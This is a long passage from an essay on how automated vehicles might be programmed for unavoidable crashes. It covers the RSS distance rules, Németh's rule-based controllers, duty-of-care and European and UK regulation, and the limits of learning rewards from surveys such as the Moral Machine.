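d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, the rear car brakes at b or more, while the front car might brake as hard as B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, the gap must be about 40 m.

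In the earlier example with 7 m gaps, car 3 was much too close to car 2. Even without accelerating first, it needed a gap of about 16 m in case car 2 braked as hard as it could. Car 2 had enough room to stop behind car 1.

RSS therefore makes car 3 responsible. Car 2 must not hit the car in front, so it brakes at 5.17 m/s² or more and lets car 3 run into it. A harm formula could decide this case either way, but the RSS answer stays the same even if car 3 carries four people and car 1 only one.

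The rule doesn't specify how hard car 2 should brake. If it brakes at 5.17 m/s², car 3 hits it with a speed difference of about 2 m/s and pushes it into car 1. At 7 m/s², the difference is about 5 m/s. Car 2 meets its duty in both cases, so designers would need a further objective to choose between them.

RSS also doesn't rank collisions for cases where the car itself has made a mistake. Suppose the car detects a parked van too late to stop, with a cyclist on the car's right and an oncoming car on its left. It will hit the van if it brakes, and the cyclist or the oncoming car if it swerves. The last RSS rule doesn't cover this case because it applies only if the car can avoid one collision without causing another. Designers therefore have to rank the three collisions, as Gerdes and Thornton do.

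### A controller built on clear rules and predictable motion

Balázs Németh, a control engineer in Budapest who also studies theology, derives five requirements from Protestant ethics in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Designers should achieve the best motion they can, because the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer described work as a divine mandate. They should be open about the system's limits, because only God is perfect. The car should not claim rights that human drivers lack, such as a right to break traffic rules because it can calculate faster. It should not distinguish between people by age, gender or social position, and it should not draw new people into a critical situation.

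His controller uses model predictive control with the cost

J = Σ [Q₁ × (path error)² + Q₂ × (speed limit − speed)² + Q₃ × (steering angle)²]

where the Q's are weights. Nothing in this cost measures harm, because the ethical requirements are constraints. The car must stay on the road, even if the pavement is empty, and keep clear of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. If no path satisfies these constraints, it continues straight ahead and brakes as hard as it can. Németh expects this to make the car predictable, so that people have a chance to get out of its way.

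He simulated a child running into the road while another car approached in the opposite lane. In the first scenario, the automated car passed between the child and the other car at a maximum speed of 40 km/h. It also did so at 60 and 80 km/h, with less steering, though at 80 km/h it had to brake harder. In the second scenario, the child was nearer the oncoming car, and the automated car passed on the child's other side without touching the pavement. In the third, an adult ran after the child and left no free path, so the car braked in a straight line and stopped before reaching them.

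None of these simulations contains an unavoidable collision. Németh acknowledges that the car might have hit the two pedestrians in the third scenario if they had been closer. The simulated pedestrians do not react to the car, and the controller receives perfect measurements. The simulations show that the controller can find a narrow gap, but they do not test whether straight braking reduces harm or helps people escape.

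Treating everyone equally also has a questionable effect. The controller represents the child and the oncoming car as obstacles that differ only in size and speed. When the vehicle passes between them, nothing in the objective makes it leave more room for the child, who would suffer far more in a collision.

A car that follows clear rules may still be unpredictable to drivers who expect it to behave differently. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite an analysis by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Goodall thinks where and when they stopped at junctions probably contributed.

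### Whether an optimal decision is a good one

Németh's earlier designs chose at random in fatal situations. His *Route selection method with ethical considerations for automated vehicles under critical situations*, presented in March 2022, contrasts cruise control at traffic lights with collisions involving several vehicles. Designers can easily reward a car for stopping at red, but in a fatal situation they face what he calls the "problem of good and bad".

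In *Consequences of an Analysis Using Biblical Analogies for Automated Vehicle Control Design*, Németh (2022) starts from the fact that an optimal controller minimises an objective that people wrote. According to the biblical texts he cites, complete knowledge of good and bad belongs to God, and people often fail to do even the good they know. He concludes that an optimal solution cannot be absolutely good. He extends the argument to controllers that imitate human drivers, since these would copy human failings.

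The first step is sound without any appeal to theology. "Optimal" only means that no available plan scores better on the chosen objective. In the traffic-light example, the optimal plan without the red-light rule was to run the light.

Some objectives are less doubtful than others. A formula that estimates injuries badly can still be much better than one that treats a collision as equal to two seconds of being stopped unnecessarily. Németh seems to accept this for crashes that need not be fatal, since he wants the car to minimise injury in them. He gives up on comparing routes only when all of them are deadly.

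The route planner in the conference paper multiplies the probability of a collision by the risk of serious injury. If some routes avoid serious or fatal injury, it considers only those. Otherwise, it rejects routes that would involve new people and chooses at random among the rest.

In his example, the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h when a pedestrian steps out. Continuing straight has an 80% chance of killing the pedestrian, and swerving right into a tree has a 75% chance of seriously injuring or killing the passengers. If a car in the opposite lane is travelling at only 40 km/h, the automated car hits it, because that collision is much less dangerous. If the oncoming car is travelling at 120 km/h, the risk in that collision rises to 90%. The planner then rejects that option because it would involve new people, and draws lots between the pedestrian and the tree.

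Németh calculates that the draw gives the pedestrian a 60% chance of survival and the passengers 62.5%. He treats the figures for serious injury as chances of death, which probably overstates the danger. With one passenger, the draw leads to 0.775 expected deaths, compared with 0.75 if the car always hits the tree. With two passengers, it leads to 1.15, compared with 0.8 if the car always goes straight. The draw therefore shares the danger almost equally, but it adds expected deaths, and the number added grows with the number of passengers.

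The people in the slower oncoming car were also not part of the emergency at first, yet the planner chose a route that hit them. They are protected only if the planner classifies every route as serious or fatal, so the threshold for "serious" matters as much as any weight.

In the December 2022 paper, Németh adds that the draw hardly changes the natural randomness of a crash. The chance that a particular pedestrian dies is the product of five probabilities: that the car is there, the pedestrian is there, the pedestrian is not paying attention, the car fails to anticipate this, and the algorithm chooses that route. Only the last comes from the draw. If the other four multiply to one in 10 million, the draw gives the pedestrian a risk of one in 20 million. But the same reasoning would excuse a rule that always hit the pedestrian, because the risk would still be only one in 10 million. Designers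 control the fifth probability, which is the pedestrian's chance of being hit once the first four events have happened.

Drawing lots also relies on a human judgement that equal chances matter more than the expected number of deaths. If people cannot write an absolutely good objective, the same limit applies to a lottery. The 2023 controller brakes straight ahead where the earlier designs drew lots. This fits better with Németh's emphasis on trust, because nobody near the car could anticipate a random swerve.

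### Whether ethics can be written as rules

Some philosophers doubt that ethics can be written down at all. John McDowell argued in 1979 that a good person's judgement cannot be codified. However carefully someone puts that judgement into rules, a case will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong. In his view, a good person notices what matters in that case without deriving it from a formula.

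Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that a fact can be a reason for an act in one situation and against it in another. For example, slowing the car quickly usually counts in favour of a manoeuvre, but it may count against it when a loaded lorry is one second behind.

A cost function can handle the lorry, because the controller predicts the rear-end collision and counts its harm against braking. Dancy could reply that the weight on each kind of harm may depend on the situation, and that designers will never finish listing the exceptions. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that moral terms must follow some pattern, since people learn them from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases. Even if they are right, the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write as a rule.

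A more practical reply is that a controller doesn't need a complete code of ethics. Imperfect rules are acceptable because it only steers and brakes, and the alternative is usually a frightened driver with a second to react. But given McDowell's argument, some crash will probably still expose a case nobody foresaw, so designers need a way to revise the rules afterwards.

Another objection is to the idea of "artificial morality" itself. A car doesn't understand death and cannot take responsibility, so perhaps nothing it does is a moral decision. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued similarly in 2015 that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, even if it does the right thing. Németh avoids this problem in his 2023 paper by claiming only to design a vehicle whose manoeuvres follow an ethical concept that people have chosen, not a vehicle that is itself ethical.

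On that view, the designers make the decision and remain responsible for it. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that engineers should aim to build safe machines rather than moral ones. This advice works while a safe manoeuvre exists, but when every manoeuvre may kill someone, designers still have to decide which one counts as safest.

The car could instead return control to a person just before the crash. Gerdes and Thornton consider this option because the automated vehicles they knew of all had an emergency switch that let the driver take over. They doubt that someone who has been doing other things could understand the situation quickly enough. In an emergency that lasts a second or two, handing over control would mostly shift the blame to that person.

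### A duty of care to everyone on the road

Gerdes later looked to the law for a rule designers would not have to invent. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says that a project with Ford began with the company's policy of always following the law. The researchers asked whether the policy applied to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic law. They found much of the answer in appeal decisions and jury instructions, which describe a duty of care that road users owe one another.

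*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the car meet its legal duties to everyone. If another road user breaks theirs and creates a danger, the car should try to avoid the collision without shifting the danger to a bystander.

Suppose an oncoming driver crosses into the car's lane. If the car brakes in its lane, each of its two passengers has a 50% chance of dying. If it swerves into the cycle lane, it saves them but has a 60% chance of killing a cyclist. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths would swerve, because swerving gives 0.6 expected deaths and braking gives 1. A car that follows the duty of care would brake, because the cyclist did nothing to create the danger and the car still owes her the same care as before. It does not need an accurate injury estimate to decide this.

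The principle also allows a car to cross a solid line to avoid a crash if the opposite lane is empty. Doing so breaks a traffic rule but endangers no one, so the car would still meet its duty of care.

However, almost every evasive manoeuvre adds some risk for somebody. If swerving had only a 0.1% chance of hitting the cyclist, most people would probably want the car to swerve. A rule against shifting danger therefore needs a threshold, and designers have to choose it before any crash, whereas courts can decide afterwards whether a driver took reasonable care.

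The word "bystander" is also hard to apply when several vehicles are already in danger. All three cars in the braking chain are part of the emergency, so the rule does not exclude any of car 2's options. Traffic law can still help, because car 3 had a duty to keep its distance. But if the automated car's own error caused the emergency and it must hit one of two pedestrians, the car owes both pedestrians the same duty and will breach that duty whichever one it hits.

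### What the law fixes and what it leaves to manufacturers

Three official texts in Europe deal directly with unavoidable harm. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 advisory rules. A 2021 amendment to the German Road Traffic Act made some of their ideas binding for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles.

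| Text | People or property | Age and other personal features | Number of people | Inside or outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | People come first | No distinctions | No trading of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people |
| German statute, 2021 | Human life comes first | No weighting | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
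| EU regulation, 2022 | No explicit ranking | No weighting | No explicit rule | People outside must not rank below people inside |

These rules would exclude some of the objectives described earlier. A car could not use the age-based ranking in ethical valence theory, and under the EU regulation it could not give its passengers' lives extra weight. The ban on using personal features might also cover an injury curve that includes a person's age, although an engineer could argue that such a curve measures how easily a person is injured rather than how much their life is worth.

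The largest remaining gap is whether the number of victims should matter. The German commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, but its members did not fully agree on cases where everyone involved is already in danger. The statute doesn't resolve this, so manufacturers have no explicit instruction on whether to count the occupants of two cars before choosing which to hit. German constitutional law may limit the answer. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning extends to software written before anyone is in danger.

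The statute also requires manufacturers to make the car enter a state of minimal risk, normally by stopping, when it can continue only by breaking a traffic law. The car can then suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. This resembles the simulation in which a car with hard lane boundaries stopped behind an obstacle, but that car had no supervisor. A supervisor can help a stopped car leave but can't help in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

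In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission published 20 non-binding recommendations. According to Reed and colleagues, the first is that automated vehicles should not increase the harm to their users or other road users, compared with a suitable benchmark for conventional driving. The fourth is to consider carefully when these vehicles may break traffic rules. In dilemmas, the experts considered a car's behaviour acceptable if it results from a fair distribution of risk throughout its driving, but they did not prescribe a choice and left the formula for that distribution to others.

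UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The second requirement is close to the last rule of RSS and, like that rule, doesn't rank collisions when the car cannot avoid them all. A UN working party has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which requires manufacturers to present a case that their system is safe.

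Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no specific rule for dilemmas either. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government asked for evidence on these principles in 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The British standard is familiar from existing law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. But Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century without a framework that brings their ideas together. It is even harder to say how a careful driver would choose between two victims, because drivers in such emergencies mostly react without choosing.

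Regulators would also learn little about these choices from a standard for overall safety. If fatal dilemmas are as rare as the earlier estimates suggest, a fleet could handle all of them badly and still have far fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers. Regulators would have to test separately how vehicles handle these dilemmas.

### An objective written by legislators

Reed and colleagues want legislators to fill this gap with an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what society wants automated vehicles to achieve. They came to this proposal by asking when a car should break the speed limit or the ban on driving on the pavement.

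Britain's Law Commission consulted the public on whether an automated car should ever speed or mount the pavement, and received 178 responses. Some respondents thought a car should never speed, while others would allow it for a few seconds to finish overtaking. A minority would never let a car onto the pavement. Most would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving.

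British law lets a driver drive on the pavement to save a life, but an automated car would have to recognise when that exception applies. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a rule for every such case. They also doubt that a car could learn the underlying values from examples, because serious collisions are rare and the examples do not show why an action was right.

Under Reed and colleagues' proposal, an international body such as the UN's road safety forum would define the form of the function, and each country would set its own values. Before enacting the function, a government would test it in simulation and consult the public. It would revise the function when cars behaved in ways people found unacceptable. Manufacturers could still give their cars different driving styles within these limits, but owners could not change the function, so Reed and colleagues reject the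 ethical knob.

They are inclined to apply the function to all driving, since nobody can define in advance the exceptional situations where it should take over. This avoids the false alarms that a separate emergency mode would produce. It would also give every manufacturer the same measure of harm, which would help cars choose compatible plans, though two cars with different versions of the software might still choose conflicting ones. Cars would switch functions at national borders.

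The main weakness is that Reed and colleagues give no formula or numbers for a function. They only list factors that might go into one, including collision risk, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Legislators would still have to choose a measure of harm, a way to divide it between people and assumptions about passengers nobody can see.

Reed and colleagues base their proposal on augmented utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarian functions score only the outcome, but this framework can also take into account the act, the agent and the people judging it, over the whole course of an event. They say it therefore avoids theorems showing that some plausible ethical requirements cannot all be satisfied together. This may be true of the general framework, which deliberately leaves the values unspecified. But once a legislature specifies them, the car will still have to rank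 one person's danger against another's, and the values may conflict with principles that the same legislature wants to keep.

Writing a function into law would not guarantee that cars follow it either, because controllers trained with the same reward can behave differently. Regulators would need to test what each car does in simulated emergencies and also check the function in its software.

Legislators would also have to find out which trade-offs the public accepts. Reed and colleagues recommend consulting all parts of society and having people experience the results in simulation. They do not explain how to turn the answers into weights, or what to do if a majority prefers a function that puts a minority, such as motorcyclists, at greater risk.

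## Learning good and bad from human judgements

Preference learning is one way to turn people's judgements into an objective. People compare possible outcomes, and a program searches for the reward function that best explains their choices, so nobody has to write the formula by hand.

People may be able to recognise a good act even if they cannot define one. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall compares ethics with translation. Experts spent years writing translation rules, but programs that learned from examples did much better. He also mentions an early automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

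Both comparisons are encouraging, but steering and translation are easier to check than a choice between two victims. A car that has learned to steer badly leaves the road, and anyone who speaks both languages can spot a bad translation. Designers can only check a car's learned choice between victims against further human judgements.

### From choices to a reward

First, people look at pairs of outcomes and say which is better. A program then gives each outcome a reward, R, and usually assumes that the rewards and the choices are related by the Bradley-Terry model:

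P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. Suppose A is hitting a wall, B is hitting a cyclist, and 75 out of 100 people prefer A. The best fit is then

R_A − R_B = ln(75 ÷ 25) = 1.10

Only the difference matters, so the program can set R_B to 0 and R_A to 1.10.

The program adjusts a neural network until its predictions match, as closely as possible, the choices people made between many pairs of outcomes. The network scores each outcome from features of the situation, such as the car's speed and the number of people on each path, so it can also score outcomes that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as the reward and trains the controller to collect as much of it as it can.

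Designers can test the model's predictions. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the rewards for A and C should differ by 2.20, and 90% of people should prefer A to C. If the real figure is very different, no single set of rewards fits people's choices.

A more serious problem for fatal situations is that the fitted reward measures how much people agree, which can differ from how bad they think an outcome is. Suppose 99% of people would rather a car scratched a door than broke someone's leg, and 99% would rather it broke a leg than killed someone. The fitted reward then differs by ln 99, or about 4.6, between each pair of outcomes. If the scratch has a reward of 0, the broken leg has −4.6 and the death −9.2.

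A controller that maximised expected reward would therefore choose an action with up to a 50% chance of killing someone, and otherwise only a scratched door, over one that was certain to break someone's leg. Hardly anyone would agree with that choice. Designers could reduce the error by asking people to compare risks as well as certain outcomes, but the two best-known surveys about automated vehicles used only certain outcomes.

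### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) report six online surveys of US residents, conducted in 2015. The table gives results from five of them.

| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
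| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if you imagine riding in it with a relative? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 376 | Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government regulates such choices, and if it does not? | Median of 21 with regulation, 59 without |

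In the remaining survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice for the participant's own car.

These answers create the same conflict between owners as the ethics settings discussed earlier. They also create a problem for preference learning, because designers have to decide which question's answers to train on. A reward fitted to what people call moral would make the car sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one fitted to what they would buy would make it protect the passenger. Surveying more people would not settle which objective is right.

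The purchase figures are weak evidence of what people would do. Participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about a product they could not yet buy, and they did not necessarily represent the US population. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in the last row may not persist. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* also cites a suggestion by Martin and colleagues that the conflict may disappear if people explicitly consider the situation both as a passenger and as a pedestrian.

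The first two rows show how much the form of the reward matters. We can treat each answer as a choice between two outcomes and assume that the reward falls by the same amount for each pedestrian killed. Approval rates of 23% for sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian and 76% for doing so to save ten then imply that the passenger's death is as bad as the deaths of 5.6 pedestrians. The same reward predicts that nearly everyone would approve of sacrificing the passenger to save 100 people, but approval in the survey levelled off at roughly three quarters.

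Designers could fit a curve that flattens as the number of pedestrians grows, but the controller would then treat 100 deaths as hardly worse than ten. A better explanation of the judgements is that some people reject the sacrifice however many lives it saves. The model cannot represent this principled minority because it turns every disagreement into a small difference in reward.

### Forty million choices

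*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website opened in 2016. Visitors saw a car that would kill one of two groups of up to five characters, depending on whether it swerved or stayed on course, and chose which outcome they preferred. Each session contained 13 such choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

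Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young people over old people. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones, roughly what would happen if visitors spared the younger group three times out of four. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a difference of about 1.1. Visitors had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

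Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

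Some differences correlated with conditions in each country. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred sparing people of high status, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. None of the six characteristics that the researchers examined, such as sex, income and religious belief, reversed a preference. This helps identify broad agreement, but designing a controller also requires knowing how strong each preference is. People in two countries can share a preference for sparing the young and still choose differently between a child and two adults.

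Someone who fitted one reward to all the answers would also have to decide whose answers count. The 130 countries each had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so without any adjustment the largest group would have over 4,000 times as much influence as the smallest. Designers could count every country equally or weight countries by population, but neither would correct for visitors having chosen to take part. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

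The format of the questions may have produced some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, revised the method and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the trolley-style choice. Someone who thinks the car should ignore age cannot say so when the only options are to kill a child or an old man.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey whose participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course was weak. The two surveys asked different questions, so both results could be right, but a controller trained on one could behave very differently from a controller trained on the other.

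### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, in two studies of 30 and 82 people. The questions were about which of two patients should receive a kidney, so the answers are only indirect evidence about driving.

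In the larger study, when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. When people disagreed, this fell to between 86% and 88%. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59%, so the answers were far from random. Participants changed their minds more often about comparisons they found difficult. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgement about sacrificing some people to save others.

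This instability affects the comparisons for which designers most need preference learning, since they can write a rule for those that nearly everyone agrees on. However, a large sample could average out many of the individual changes, and Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether the group's overall preference was unstable.

However, averaging people's answers hides whether they disagree with each other or are each unsure. If 86% of answers favour A, its Bradley-Terry score is 1.82 higher than B's, whether 14% of people firmly believe in B or everybody chooses B 14% of the time. Designers would be overruling a minority in the first case and averaging out each person's hesitation in the second.

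### What people do in simulators

Designers might prefer to learn from what people do. Researchers cannot put drivers in real danger, so many use virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on the method, 26 of them experimental.

The largest gaps between people's moral judgements and their actions are in the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people is to push someone in front of a tram. In one experiment with 40 people, 70% pushed in virtual reality, but only 20% endorsed pushing in a survey. A controller trained on the actions would learn the opposite rule from one trained on the judgements.

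Driving dilemmas seem to produce smaller gaps between methods. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with text descriptions and found that the method had little influence on moral decisions. Participants mostly minimised harm in both, although less so under time pressure.

Other driving experiments in the review gave conflicting results on self-sacrifice. In one with 189 participants, about 70% were willing to sacrifice themselves when this would save five to seven pedestrians. In another, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves. Since nobody in a simulator can die, even a clear result would leave some doubt about what people would do on a real road.

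Actions under pressure may also reveal more about skill than about values. In one study, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Some of them faced five pedestrians on one path and nobody on the other, yet more than a third of this group failed to take the empty path. They are very unlikely to have wanted to hit five people. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked left and right less often during the critical moments, so they may have missed the empty path. A program that treated every action as a preference would learn these mistakes too.

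### Whether a popular preference is a good one

Even perfectly stable answers would not show that a preference is right. Moral Machine visitors tended to spare people of higher status, and this tendency was stronger in more unequal countries. A controller that learned this preference would repeat an existing injustice in a new setting and break the German and European rules against using personal features.

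Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how a car should behave, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars. They also warn that a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain that choice to an angry public when an automated car kills a child. They do not claim, however, that the public should decide.

This is a good reason to find out what people will tolerate, but it does not make their preferences the right objective. Designers could choose an objective on other grounds and use surveys to learn which parts people would reject or need explained. Public attitudes can also change. In one group of virtual-reality experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, participants chose to minimise harm more often when they saw others do so.

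van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, make a related argument about robots in general. They point out that not everyone can take part in choosing a robot's values, so someone has to have the authority to choose. They also argue that a robot can match people's values closely and still do something unacceptable. They want designers to make sure that the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and that its assessment can be revised. For a car, this would mean looking closely at its worst choices as well as its average agreement with a survey.

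### A controller trained on two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used preference learning to train a controller for unavoidable collisions. It takes over when braking cannot prevent a crash and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, then trained the controller on 160 of them and tested it on the other 40.

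In each scenario, the manoeuvre that hits the fewest pedestrians is labelled "utilitarian". Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. The program fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to their answers and trained the controller on a weighted sum of this reward (0.7) and a basic safety reward (0.3).

The trained controller agreed with the utilitarian label in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it directly on the basic reward, without the human preferences, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the controller had faithfully learned ethics "as humans live it".

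The two percentages are not directly comparable. The first is 17 correct answers out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 58%. The second is the highest point on a training curve, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. The difference is still large enough to suggest that something went wrong when the human preferences were included, but it does not show that the raters' morality was the cause.

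The controller's choices suggest another explanation. Swerving left was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. A program that always swerved left would score 50%, but the trained controller never swerved left. If the test scenarios had the same mix, it got 17 of the 20 other scenarios right and all 20 "left" scenarios wrong, so it was good at minimising casualties except when that required swerving left.

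A dislike of swerving cannot easily explain this, because the controller did swerve right. Self-sacrifice does not explain it well either. The utilitarian label counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that killed the passengers and spared everyone outside would normally count as correct. A fault in the fitted reward or in the training seems at least as likely. One of the paper's figure captions describes the fitted reward as "overfitting to human preference noise", which conflicts with the claim that the controller learned the raters' values faithfully.

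The researchers also trained a "Kantian" controller, for which the correct action was always to stay on course. It learned this reliably, and they treat the result as a check that the training worked. But a program that did not use any information about the scenario would also get every answer right if it always stayed on course. The result shows that the controller could learn to repeat one action, but the training could still have a fault that appears only when the correct action varies.

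The label is also a poor version of Kant's ethics because it is constant, so it rules out swerving even into an empty space. The paper's optional penalty for swerving into a pedestrian would allow that swerve.

With two raters, nobody can tell a widely shared moral view from one person's habits or mistakes. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their findings to these two raters. They do not report how often the raters preferred the manoeuvre that hit fewer pedestrians, although this would be the most direct test of their explanation. If the raters usually preferred it, the controller did not learn its behaviour from them.

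Another simple test would be to swap left and right in every scenario. If the controller's choices depended on who was on each path, they would swap too. If it still never swerved left, the fault would be in the software or the training data.

### Learning from ordinary behaviour

A program could learn from recordings of people's normal behaviour rather than from judgements they are asked to give. Wu and Lin proposed an early method of this kind in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). Designers write a reward for the task alone, such as reaching a destination. The program compares the controller's behaviour with human behaviour in the same state. It subtracts reward when the controller favours an action that people almost never take, and adds reward when the controller neglects one that people nearly always take. The size of the adjustment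 depends on how much the two patterns of behaviour differ.

Wu and Lin tested this in simple simulations. In one, a car on a busy road was rewarded for avoiding collisions and driving straight, but not for avoiding the injured cats lying in some lanes. With the adjustment, it hit far fewer cats and had about as many collisions as before. In another, the car learned to pick up confused elderly people stranded in traffic, and its driving score fell slightly.

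However, the "human" data came from a program that followed rules written by the researchers. The experiments show that the method can recover those rules, but not that it can find good ones in real behaviour. The rule in the first simulation put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars. This would be a terrible priority if the other cars had people in them, and the method would teach it just as readily as a sensible one.

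Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do. That is reasonable for widely shared norms such as stopping to help an injured person, and they limit the method to such norms. But there is no normal behaviour to copy when choosing between two fatal collisions. Designers would also have to set the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always", and the weights on the two adjustments.

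Real driving logs would contain very few useful examples, since only about one vehicle is involved in a fatal crash for every 105 million km driven. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one in 100 of those vehicles was in a situation with a real choice between victims. To collect 200 examples, the number of scenarios in the Ethical Decision Head, researchers would need logs from 2.1 trillion km of driving, which is about as far as all vehicles in the United States travel in five months.

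Crash logs would be hard to learn from. As Awad and colleagues note, drivers who die cannot say whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may never have realised that they did. A log can record that a driver swerved right, but not whether they saw a cyclist there or later approved of their choice. Near misses are much more common, but they mostly show how to avoid a crash.

### Rules first, then learning, then explanations

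Goodall warned in 2014 that a program might copy how people behave instead of what they believe. A driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and few people would want an automated vehicle to copy that. Goodall therefore proposed introducing learning in phases.

In the first phase, the car follows published rules that most people accept. Under these rules, injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and the car should prioritise protecting vulnerable road users. If two manoeuvres would cause similar injuries, it uses a safety score developed with the help of ethicists. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, it brakes and tries to evade the collision.

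In the second phase, a neural network learns from simulations and recordings of crashes and near misses. People take as much time as they need to score the possible actions, so the network does not learn to copy panicked drivers. The original rules still apply, and the network chooses only among the actions they allow. Goodall also wanted a wide range of training scenarios, because a network trained on too few could learn morals nobody intended.

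The Ethical Decision Head resembles this phase but lacks its main safeguard, fixed limits. Its basic safety reward is one term in a sum and has less than half the weight of the learned preferences, so a strong enough preference could in principle outweigh it. Fixed limits would prevent this, but the controller would not have learned to swerve left from them.

In the third phase, the car explains its decisions in ordinary language so that investigators can understand its behaviour and correct it. This would also make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a strong bias towards its own customers in a neural network. Goodall thought such a bias might otherwise be discovered only through long-term crash statistics. He expected software to extract simple rules from the network and turn them into sentences. But he noted that these rules do not represent every decision accurately, so investigators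 would still have to test an explanation by changing the scenario and checking whether the car's choice changed as predicted.
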